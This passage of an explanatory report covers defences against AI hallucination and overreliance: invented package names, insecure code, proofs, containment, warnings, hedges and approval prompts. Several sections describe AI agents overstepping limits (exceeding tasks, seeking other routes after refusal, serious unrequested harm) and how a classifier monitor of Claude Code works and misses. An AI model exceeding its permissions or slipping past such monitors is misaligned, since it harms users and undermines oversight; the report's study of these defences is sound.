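*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* tested this on eight small open models, with 1,000 requests in each of four programming languages and five retrieved entries per request. The table shows the average share of recommended packages that did not exist. Each model counts equally in this average, so the first Python figure is slightly lower than the 24.7% given earlier, which pools all the models' answers.

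| Language | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |
| All four | 29.7% | 18.1% |

Retrieval did better overall than the six other defences in the comparison, but it made JavaScript answers worse for seven of the eight models, with one small Gemma model rising from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect the cause was the npm index or the search settings, which they kept the same for every language. A team that tested retrieval only on Python would have expected it to help with JavaScript too. The models tested are much smaller than most commercial assistants, so these percentages are a poor guide to how those assistants would perform.

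The researchers also told the models to install made-up packages, as a developer might after copying a false name from a tutorial. Without retrieval, 77.2% of the Python packages that Gemma 4B named in response were invented. Retrieval lowered that to 11.4%, the best result in the test, but the rate with retrieval stayed above 40% in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and language.

The reliability of retrieval depends on the documents it finds. A search of the company documentation that led agents to install strangers' packages would have returned the same package names. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when a search finds nothing useful, the usual way of scoring models still rewards a guess.

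### Comparing several answers

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A program could have flagged the question without knowing the right date, because the answers disagreed. Sampling methods do this by putting the same question to the model several times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and treating disagreement as a sign of guessing.

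Asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers multiplies the computation needed, and it catches only errors that vary between answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct answer is 1, so a majority vote would have picked a wrong number.

Repeated sampling misses the invented package names that the model gives consistently, and these matter most to an attacker. In the repeat test by Spracklen and colleagues, 43% of the invented names appeared all ten times, so even a filter that accepted only names with that level of consistency would have let them through.

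In the comparison of defences, asking a model to review its own answer up to five times lowered the average rate of invented packages from 29.7% to 25.6%. Making the model always choose the most likely next piece of text gave the same average without any rounds of review.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Models guess partly because guessing raises their test scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

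They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

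| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with the penalty | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | "I don't know" |

A suitable confidence threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, and a model's own default may be far too low for security work. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, given no threshold, tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%.

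A model may not follow a threshold stated in its prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the rule on 12 versions of four small open models. With a threshold of 75%, they declined to answer 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model abstains based on how likely its answer is to be correct.

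Four leading models responded better to the threshold in a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, which Moon describes. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that never answered.

Ordinary software can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model, in a separate chat, whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability that the answer was correct. A program withheld any answer below the threshold. A stricter threshold therefore never lets more answers through, but the probabilities have to be accurate for the questions users ask. When Moon fitted the probabilities on one collection of trivia questions and applied them to another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than the simple "I abstain" line.

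Developers can also reward abstention during training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists several methods for this but notes that researchers still evaluate the resulting models with right-or-wrong scoring. A few newer benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS, account for abstention.

Even a model that followed the threshold perfectly would still give wrong answers when it was confident in them. This matters for insecure code, which models often write with confidence. For instance, a model may be confident in a database command built by joining strings together, because that pattern is common in public code.

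### Looking up a package, or allowing only real names

Package names are easier to check than most facts because each registry has a complete list. A program collects the names from the model's code and install commands and removes components that come with the programming language. It then converts import names to install names where they differ and looks up each one in the registry. If the registry has no such package, the program can block the installation or ask the model to try again.

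PackMonitor, by Liu and colleagues, prevents a language model from writing invented package names. A model writes a name in short pieces, choosing each one according to its probability. When PackMonitor detects a "pip install" command, it rules out every piece that can't lead to a name on its list, which held 706,618 PyPI packages in the experiments. For example, the model might start to write "google-protobuf" but can't finish it because no package on the list has that name.

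Liu and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without PackMonitor, the models invented between 3% and 8% of the packages they named. With it they invented none, but responses took 7% to 28% longer. Earlier, retraining had cut one model's rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7% on a different set of questions, but the share of programming exercises the model solved fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left that share unchanged.

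The zero applies to names that follow "pip install" in a chat reply. The experiments did not cover files that list a project's packages, or agents that install packages themselves. PackMonitor can also turn an invented name into a real but wrong one. For example, if the model needs the package protobuf but has already written "google-", it can only continue to a package whose name begins that way. The wrong package may then install without an error. Liu and colleagues measured whether the names existed, not whether they suited the task.

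### Why a real package may still be unsafe

A registry lookup no longer catches an invented package name once an attacker registers it. The lookup also doesn't show whether a package suits the task or whether an attacker has tampered with one of its dependencies.

Some detectors therefore look at a package's metadata, such as its age, author and links. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) presents a detector with two layers. The first rejects names that aren't on PyPI. The second is a classifier that examines ten features of the packages that are, and relies mostly on whether PyPI lists a maintainer and a GitHub link. The detector checked 823 names from AI-written code and flagged 179. Of these, 90 were on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have let them through.

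Raj and Sahu conclude that squatters or low-quality lookalikes were already using half of the models' invented names, which is probably an overestimate. Their program collects import names as well as install names, and 54 of its 90 flags were for pil, faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage, which are the correct import names of real projects. For example, a program that loads PIL is correct if the developer has installed Pillow. The detector converts import names to install names only when the lookup fails. This prevents attackers from evading it by registering an import name, but it also causes false alarms on correct code. Raj and Sahu did not establish whether any of the 90 packages was malicious.

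A simple rule that flags any package with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link worked as well as Raj and Sahu's classifier. An attacker could get past this rule by adding a link, but Raj and Sahu did not test this. The rule's high score is also based on only 2 to 12 invented names for each model.

Hillah and colleagues' detector gives each warning a probability, such as 98% for a name missing from PyPI and 30% for a recently registered package with no named author. A company could then block anything above 90% and send anything else above 20% to a reviewer. The 30% is an informed guess, equivalent to having seen 3 bad packages in 10, so it falls to 3 in 11, or 27%, if a reviewer clears one such package. In 600 programs written for requests about obscure or invented libraries, the metadata check raised ten flags that a lookup would have missed. Those flags concerned two packages,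 neither of which was shown to be malicious.

An approved list blocks every package by default until someone in the organisation has reviewed it, so an attacker gains nothing by registering a new name. PackMonitor can use such a list instead of PyPI's. But a company gets wider protection by enforcing the list when packages are installed, for example through a private registry, because this also covers agents and names that people type themselves.

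| Package that the model suggests | Registry lookup | Metadata check | Approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has registered the name | Stops it | Lookup stops it first | Stops it |
| An attacker registered it last week | Misses it | May flag it | Stops it |
| An attacker gave it convincing metadata | Misses it | Probably misses it | Stops it |
| It is harmless but wrong for the task | Misses it | May flag it | Stops it unless someone approved it for other work |
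| It is on the list, but a new version contains malware | Misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it unless the list fixes the version |

The protection from a list of approved packages depends on the quality of the reviews, and the list takes continuing work to maintain. If each new package takes a week to approve, developers have a reason to bypass the list. A reviewer who approves a package because an assistant recommended it repeats the overreliance that the list is meant to prevent.

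### Prompts, scanners and tests for insecure code

Code cannot be confirmed secure by looking it up in a registry, so it needs other checks. The easiest measure is to ask the model to write secure code, but the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested still wrote mostly insecure solutions when given a general reminder. A precise instruction, such as "use parameterised queries", gives the model clearer guidance. But someone has to anticipate the flaw to write that instruction, and prompting alone does not show whether the model complied.

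Static analysis examines code without running it. In the student search described earlier, a scanner could follow the visitor's text from the web page into the database command and warn that the program joins the two. It would find the flaw even if every tester had typed "Ann", and it would work the same way every time, whether a person or a language model had written the code.

Scanners work best on patterns that somebody has already written a rule for, and less well on flaws that depend on what the program is for. If a page lets any student open any other student's record, each line of code may look normal, and the scanner has no information about who should have access. The password check whose response time revealed usernames is a similar case. Scanners also raise false alarms, which take time to rule out.

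A short list of warnings can also mislead. The comparison of package defences included DoLa, a method that adjusts how a model chooses its words. The scanner Semgrep found almost no poor coding patterns in the programs generated with DoLa, but it wasn't checking for invented packages. When the same models recommended packages, DoLa had the highest average rate of invented ones, 38.0%.

Security tests, which attack the running program, can catch flaws that no scanner rule describes, but only if somebody thought to try an input that triggers them. Fuzzing widens the search by automatically generating large numbers of inputs and watching for crashes, but it can't try every input. An eight-byte input has about 18 quintillion possible values, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years.

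### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover all of those inputs at once. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models suit this work because their hallucinations do no damage. If a model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

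Until recently, proofs took too much work for all but a few important programs. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. By late 2025, language models could write small programs together with their proofs, but success varied widely between systems for writing verified code. *can we secure ai with formal methods november december 2025* (2025) gives success rates of 27% for Lean, 44% for Verus and 82% for Dafny.

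In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that a model could do this for widely used software. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, then proved that 239 entry points (places where other software can call a library) in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, and a separate tool, Rocq, checked them.

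The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Another could make a program write outside its permitted memory while decompressing a file. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code. Proof gives the strongest result of any code check here because, within its limits, it covers every input.

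However, RBC-Ukraine reports that the proofs cover only programs that run one task at a time, on one type of processor, in a model of the Linux operating system. They also cover only the properties in their specifications. The student search could be proven never to crash and still give every record to an attacker. To rule that out, someone would have to specify which records each visitor may see. If that specification is wrong, the checker will still accept a proof that the program meets it.

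A proof may also describe something slightly different from the software people run. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which model produced a reply. The system exists as a paper, a formal description and working code, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the three match, so someone has to read the formal statements by hand to check. Even a flawless proof would show only which model produced the reply, not whether the reply is true.

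### Containment

All the measures so far are meant to prevent or find errors. Containment limits what the errors that still get through can do, by restricting permissions, isolating the work and making changes reversible. The underlying problem is that an application can give its model too much power, which OWASP's 2025 list covers in a separate entry, "Excessive Agency".

Suppose a coding agent installs a malicious package and no check catches it. On a developer's laptop, the package's installation script might find 30 saved passwords and access keys. In an isolated environment that holds a single key, valid for one project, the same mistake would expose only that key. If the environment also blocks connections to unknown servers, the script may have nowhere to send it.

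Permissions matter in the same way when there is no attacker, as in the Replit case. An agent that only needs to read records should have an account that can't change them. If an agent needs a dangerous power, software can limit how often it uses that power. A security assistant limited to disconnecting two machines an hour could still cut off the backup server by mistake, but it couldn't shut down the whole network.

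Reversible changes give people time to discover and undo a mistake. An agent can edit a copy of a project while the original stays as it was, and a database can hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. The means of recovery must be out of the agent's reach, or the same error may destroy it. The 30-day delay also doesn't help if nobody notices a wrong deletion before it ends.

A company can replace a stolen password, but some harm can't be undone, such as an attacker reading a customer's medical record. Isolation also ends when the software goes into use. An insecure login page does no damage in a test environment, but it needs access to real accounts to work. Containment also limits only what the software can do, so no permission setting would have kept the man with bromide poisoning from buying sodium bromide.

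## Do warnings and interface design make people check?

A clear warning might have kept the man with bromide poisoning from acting on what he read. Warnings and interface design are meant to change what people do with an answer. They work if people reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. Both rates matter because a measure that makes people distrust everything will also reduce the number of errors they accept.

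### Warnings on every answer

Many chatbots display a fixed line warning that AI can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Because the line appears with both right and wrong answers, it can't help users decide which ones to check. The table compares it with a selective warning, using invented numbers. In this example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the selective warning appears on 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

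| | Answers with the warning | Wrong answers among them | Error rate with the warning | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed warning | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | No such answers |
| Selective warning | 170 | 80 | 47% | 2.4% |

A user can find 80 errors by checking 170 answers with the selective warning, but would have to check about 800 with the fixed one.

A statement of the product's limits can be more useful than a general warning because it applies to only some answers. If a company states that its coding assistant has no information on packages published after January, a developer has a reason to look up anything newer. Labels on AI-generated text help people who didn't prompt the model themselves, such as a manager reading a report. But a label doesn't show which sentence is wrong, and it depends on people applying it, as the curl project found with its rule on declaring AI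 use.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a fixed disclaimer and two other designs on 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was randomly chosen to be good or bad.

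One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The highlighting group saw advice with the model's low-probability words marked in red or pink. The last group saw advice that gave the reasoning but not the answer, so participants had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer. For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as accepting it.

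| | Logic: bad advice accepted | Logic: good advice rejected | Jars: bad advice accepted | Jars: good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Fixed disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Answer left out | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

On the logic questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good advice accepted to bad advice accepted (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the warning was the same every time. The disclaimer may have prompted people to reread the argument. The result may also be chance, because it was the only significant one among 12 comparisons of that ratio, and the disclaimer had no clear effect on the jar task.

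Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may not last, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

### What a disclaimer does for legal liability

A disclaimer can protect the company that wrote it even if it prevents no errors. In many legal systems, people who claim damages for a false statement must show that it was reasonable to rely on it, and a clear warning makes that harder. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT summarized a lawsuit for a journalist and falsely said the host had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the output.

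This protection has limits. Air Canada lost its case even though the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy. Terms of use generally don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as a patient whose doctor consulted a model. Some liability can't be waived by contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. Under it, manufacturers can't use contract terms to escape liability for injuries from defective products.

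A disclaimer also doesn't remove the user's duties. A court can fine a lawyer for citing cases that a chatbot invented, even if the chatbot's maker clearly warned about errors.

### Uncertainty in the answer itself

A model can also express doubt about a particular answer, for example by starting with "I'm not sure, but...". People tend to rely on confidently worded answers, so hedged wording should make them more careful.

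Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024). Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw eight answers based on Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of them wrong. In one group, half of the AI answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like...". In another group, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like...".

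| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person hedges | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 59.9% | 11.3% |

People without AI did better on the questions that the AI got wrong, answering 35.3% of them incorrectly, but worse on the questions it got right, answering 22.1% incorrectly. Over all eight questions, first-person hedges raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The smaller improvement with impersonal hedges was not statistically significant.

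The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably helped because they led people to check other sources, where they could find out whether the answer was right. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the rest. If people can't check, random hedges only make them doubt right and wrong answers equally.

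Within each group, people accepted wrong answers less often when they were hedged, but they also rejected right answers more often. With impersonal hedges, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 67% to 52%, and the share of right answers rejected rose from 5% to 17%. With first-person hedges, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 56% to 48%, and the share of right answers rejected rose from about 7% to 11%.

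Hedging some answers can also make the unhedged ones look reliable. One participant wrote that if the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. A few participants thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability, which would give them little reason to check the answers.

Other experiments suggest that the exact wording matters a great deal. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Chat models also produced "I'm not sure" more often than any other hedge, and many people may discard a correct answer that begins with it.

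Hedges are most useful when they match the model's chance of being wrong. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence. Readers then estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting can show which part of an answer to check. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to compare pairs of cars and choose the one with more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, with 90 people, those using a language model took about 1.6 minutes per comparison, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using an ordinary search engine. Both groups did well on four easy comparisons.

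The fifth comparison included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model often gave the wrong cargo space. Only 47% of the model's users chose the right car, compared with 93% of people using the search engine. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), explains that the model gave the space with the rear seats up. The figure was oddly small for a large car, but nobody who received it asked again.

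In the second experiment, 120 people used a language model, and some saw red highlighting on any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. On the hard comparison, 74% of people without highlighting chose the wrong car, compared with 47% of those who saw only red highlighting and 42% of those who also saw green highlighting on the more certain measurements. Accuracy on the easy comparisons stayed high in all groups, so the highlighting didn't noticeably make people reject right answers.

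The improvement came mainly from people asking follow-up questions. Among those whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 without it.

The experiment's conditions favoured highlighting. The researchers had set up the model so that its likely error came with low confidence and a second question would usually produce the right figure. In real use, a model may repeat its mistake, as ChatGPT did when Steven Schwartz asked it whether a made-up court case was real. A model may also assign high confidence to an error, such as a package name that it invents every time. That name would not be highlighted in red, and a two-colour design could show it in green.

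Highlighting worked less well in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, where it marked words in a logical argument. Participants who saw highlighting accepted less of the bad advice than those who saw plain advice (38% instead of 56%), but they also rejected more of the good advice (48% instead of 34%). The second difference was not statistically significant. A highlighted word can have a low probability just because the model had several good ways to phrase the sentence, and participants had no source in which to look the word up.

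Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious errors are. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, these rates would mean that users accept 18 fewer wrong answers and reject 126 more right ones, which is seven right answers rejected for each error avoided. That could be worthwhile for commands that delete data, but may not be for suggestions about how to name a variable.

### Explanations and sources

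An explanation or a link can give users something to check or just make the answer look more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links on 308 people. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

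| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. When Theta was wrong, explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question: 28% wanted to when they saw an explanation, compared with 65% when they saw only the answer. Sources alone improved both figures in the table, but adding an explanation removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

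Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link, and people opened at least one source for only 26% of the answers that included links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People who click may be more careful anyway, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference.

These links were real and relevant, and most led to accurate information, but real products sometimes cite pages that don't support the answer. Links can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. Participants who saw a wrong answer with sources rated their confidence at 5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for those who saw only the answer.

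Some explanations contained contradictions that revealed the error. One wrong answer from Theta put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The comparison is rough because only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and they concerned different questions from the others. As models become more consistent, users will probably have fewer such clues.

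Explanations and sources help most when they make checking easier. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT had to calculate how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square, but it assumed the wrong board size. One participant first accepted the answer, then found the mistake by checking sources. The participant needed to check only the board size to see that the answer was wrong.

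By Lijo's formula, if a link to the exact passage cuts a check from 5 minutes to 1, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile falls from 0.85% to 1 / (600 − 10), or about 0.17%. A link to a 200-page manual would hardly change that threshold, but it could make the answer look well researched.

The same applies to explanations of code. A developer can check an assistant's claim that line 12 passes the visitor's text to a database query as a separate parameter, but the claim that the query is secure because it follows standard practice gives the developer nothing specific to check. However, a precise explanation of one line can draw attention away from a flaw elsewhere in the code. Sources have a further weakness in security because an attacker may have written them. For example, a malicious package's own page is poor evidence that the package is safe.

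### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they see or accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, not a language model, identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, waiting 30 seconds, or choosing their own answer. The analysis covered 199 people.

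When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if there was a forcing step. With the forcing step, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing step recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors.

Across all meals, however, the two groups found the right ingredient about equally often, 56% of the time without forcing and 57% with it. Forcing must therefore have led people to reject more correct suggestions. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so people rejected an estimated 28% of correct suggestions without forcing and 33% with it. These estimates are rough because the 56% and 57% averages come from a statistical model.

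Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from them. The designs may therefore be least helpful to the people who most need to slow down.

A forcing step can also make good advice take too much effort to use. In Bo and colleagues' jar task, leaving out the answer raised the share of good advice people rejected from 9% to 33%, and nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. All four groups also had to answer alone first, which is another forcing step, but people who then saw plain advice still accepted 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions.

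Forcing therefore suits rare decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. A security tool could reasonably require an analyst to fill in a form recording what a machine does before it shows a recommendation to disconnect that machine. If the form appeared forty times a day, the analyst would probably start filling it in without thinking.

### What an approval prompt shows

With agents, the most common forcing step is the approval prompt, where the agent stops before an action and waits for the user to allow it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some prompts that show only a question such as "Allow this action?", some that show the command, and some that also explain why it might be risky. The most informative displays are plans and previews of file changes. Most prompts for commands show just the command on a single line.

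Users can't always tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

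A plain-language description is easier to read, but the agent usually writes it, so it will probably repeat any mistake in the agent's reasoning. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, recommends putting the software's own warning before the agent's description. It also recommends showing hidden characters, which can disguise a command, as codes. Users should be able to refuse requests on a locked phone, but not approve them.

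In the earlier example, a security assistant mistook a backup server for a compromised machine. A prompt reading "Disconnect compromised machine?" repeats the mistake. A better prompt would show the machine's name, owner and purpose from the company's records, and show that the machine sends data at the same time every night. The analyst could then check the assistant's conclusion against information the assistant didn't write.

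Even a clear approval prompt may cover the wrong thing. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permitted folders but did more than the task required. Agents also tend to look for another way when a user refuses a request, which helps only if the user objected to the method rather than the action itself. The study suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone.

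### Approval rates and fatigue

Anthropic has published approval rates for Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% for August.

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. People may also approve requests without trusting the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with work.

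A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic had an outside company do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most prompts with an automatic check.

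Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on. On these figures, showing fewer prompts would still leave most dangerous commands unnoticed, unless the prompts also became easier to judge.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or chosen not to see further prompts for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An exception can also be much broader than it looks. If a user allows every Python command, the agent can run almost anything by putting it in a Python script.

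### Designs that ask less often

A tool can ask for approval less often by having the user approve a plan instead of every step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have noticed a danger. A sensible plan can also lead to a harmful command that the plan didn't mention.

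Another option is to let the agent act freely inside an isolated environment and ask permission only when it needs something outside. This can remove most permission prompts, but someone has to set up the environment correctly and adjust it whenever the agent needs new access.

A third approach uses software to check an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced Claude Code's auto mode as a preview in March, and the mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August. Simple actions, such as reading files, run unchecked. A second model, called a classifier, checks riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then usually tries a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

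The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to rate a bad action as safe. For example, if the agent describes a dangerous command in calm terms, a human reviewer would see that description but the classifier would not.

In the test with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. It did slightly worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. In ordinary use by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions.

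Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. People chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

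Users can approve fewer of an agent's steps without supervising it less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong. Interrupting prevents harm only if users are watching and the harm happens slowly enough for them to stop it.

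### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

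The requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it. It is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most general coding assistants and office chatbots are not classed as high-risk.

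Article 14 requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible, but it doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness alone may achieve little. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew that the automated checks were limited but still missed most of the silent errors. A provider that only adds a fixed warning would have little evidence that overseers will catch mistakes. It would have much better evidence if it planted known errors in test sessions and counted how many the overseers rejected, especially if it also counted the correct outputs they rejected.

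## Does training people help?

A company can also train its staff to catch a model's errors. Different kinds of training help with different errors.

| Teaching | Example | Error it could help catch | Error it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of how models fail | A lesson explaining that models invent package names | A package that doesn't exist, because the developer now looks names up | A flaw in code that looks normal |
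| Practice with real failures in one's own field | Reviewing AI-written code in which a trainer has planted flaws | A database command built by joining strings | A kind of flaw the exercises left out |
| Subject expertise | Years of work on login systems | A password check whose response time reveals usernames | An error the expert doesn't stop to look for |

General knowledge, like a fixed warning, can make people check more often but doesn't tell them which answer is wrong.

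### Lessons about how models fail

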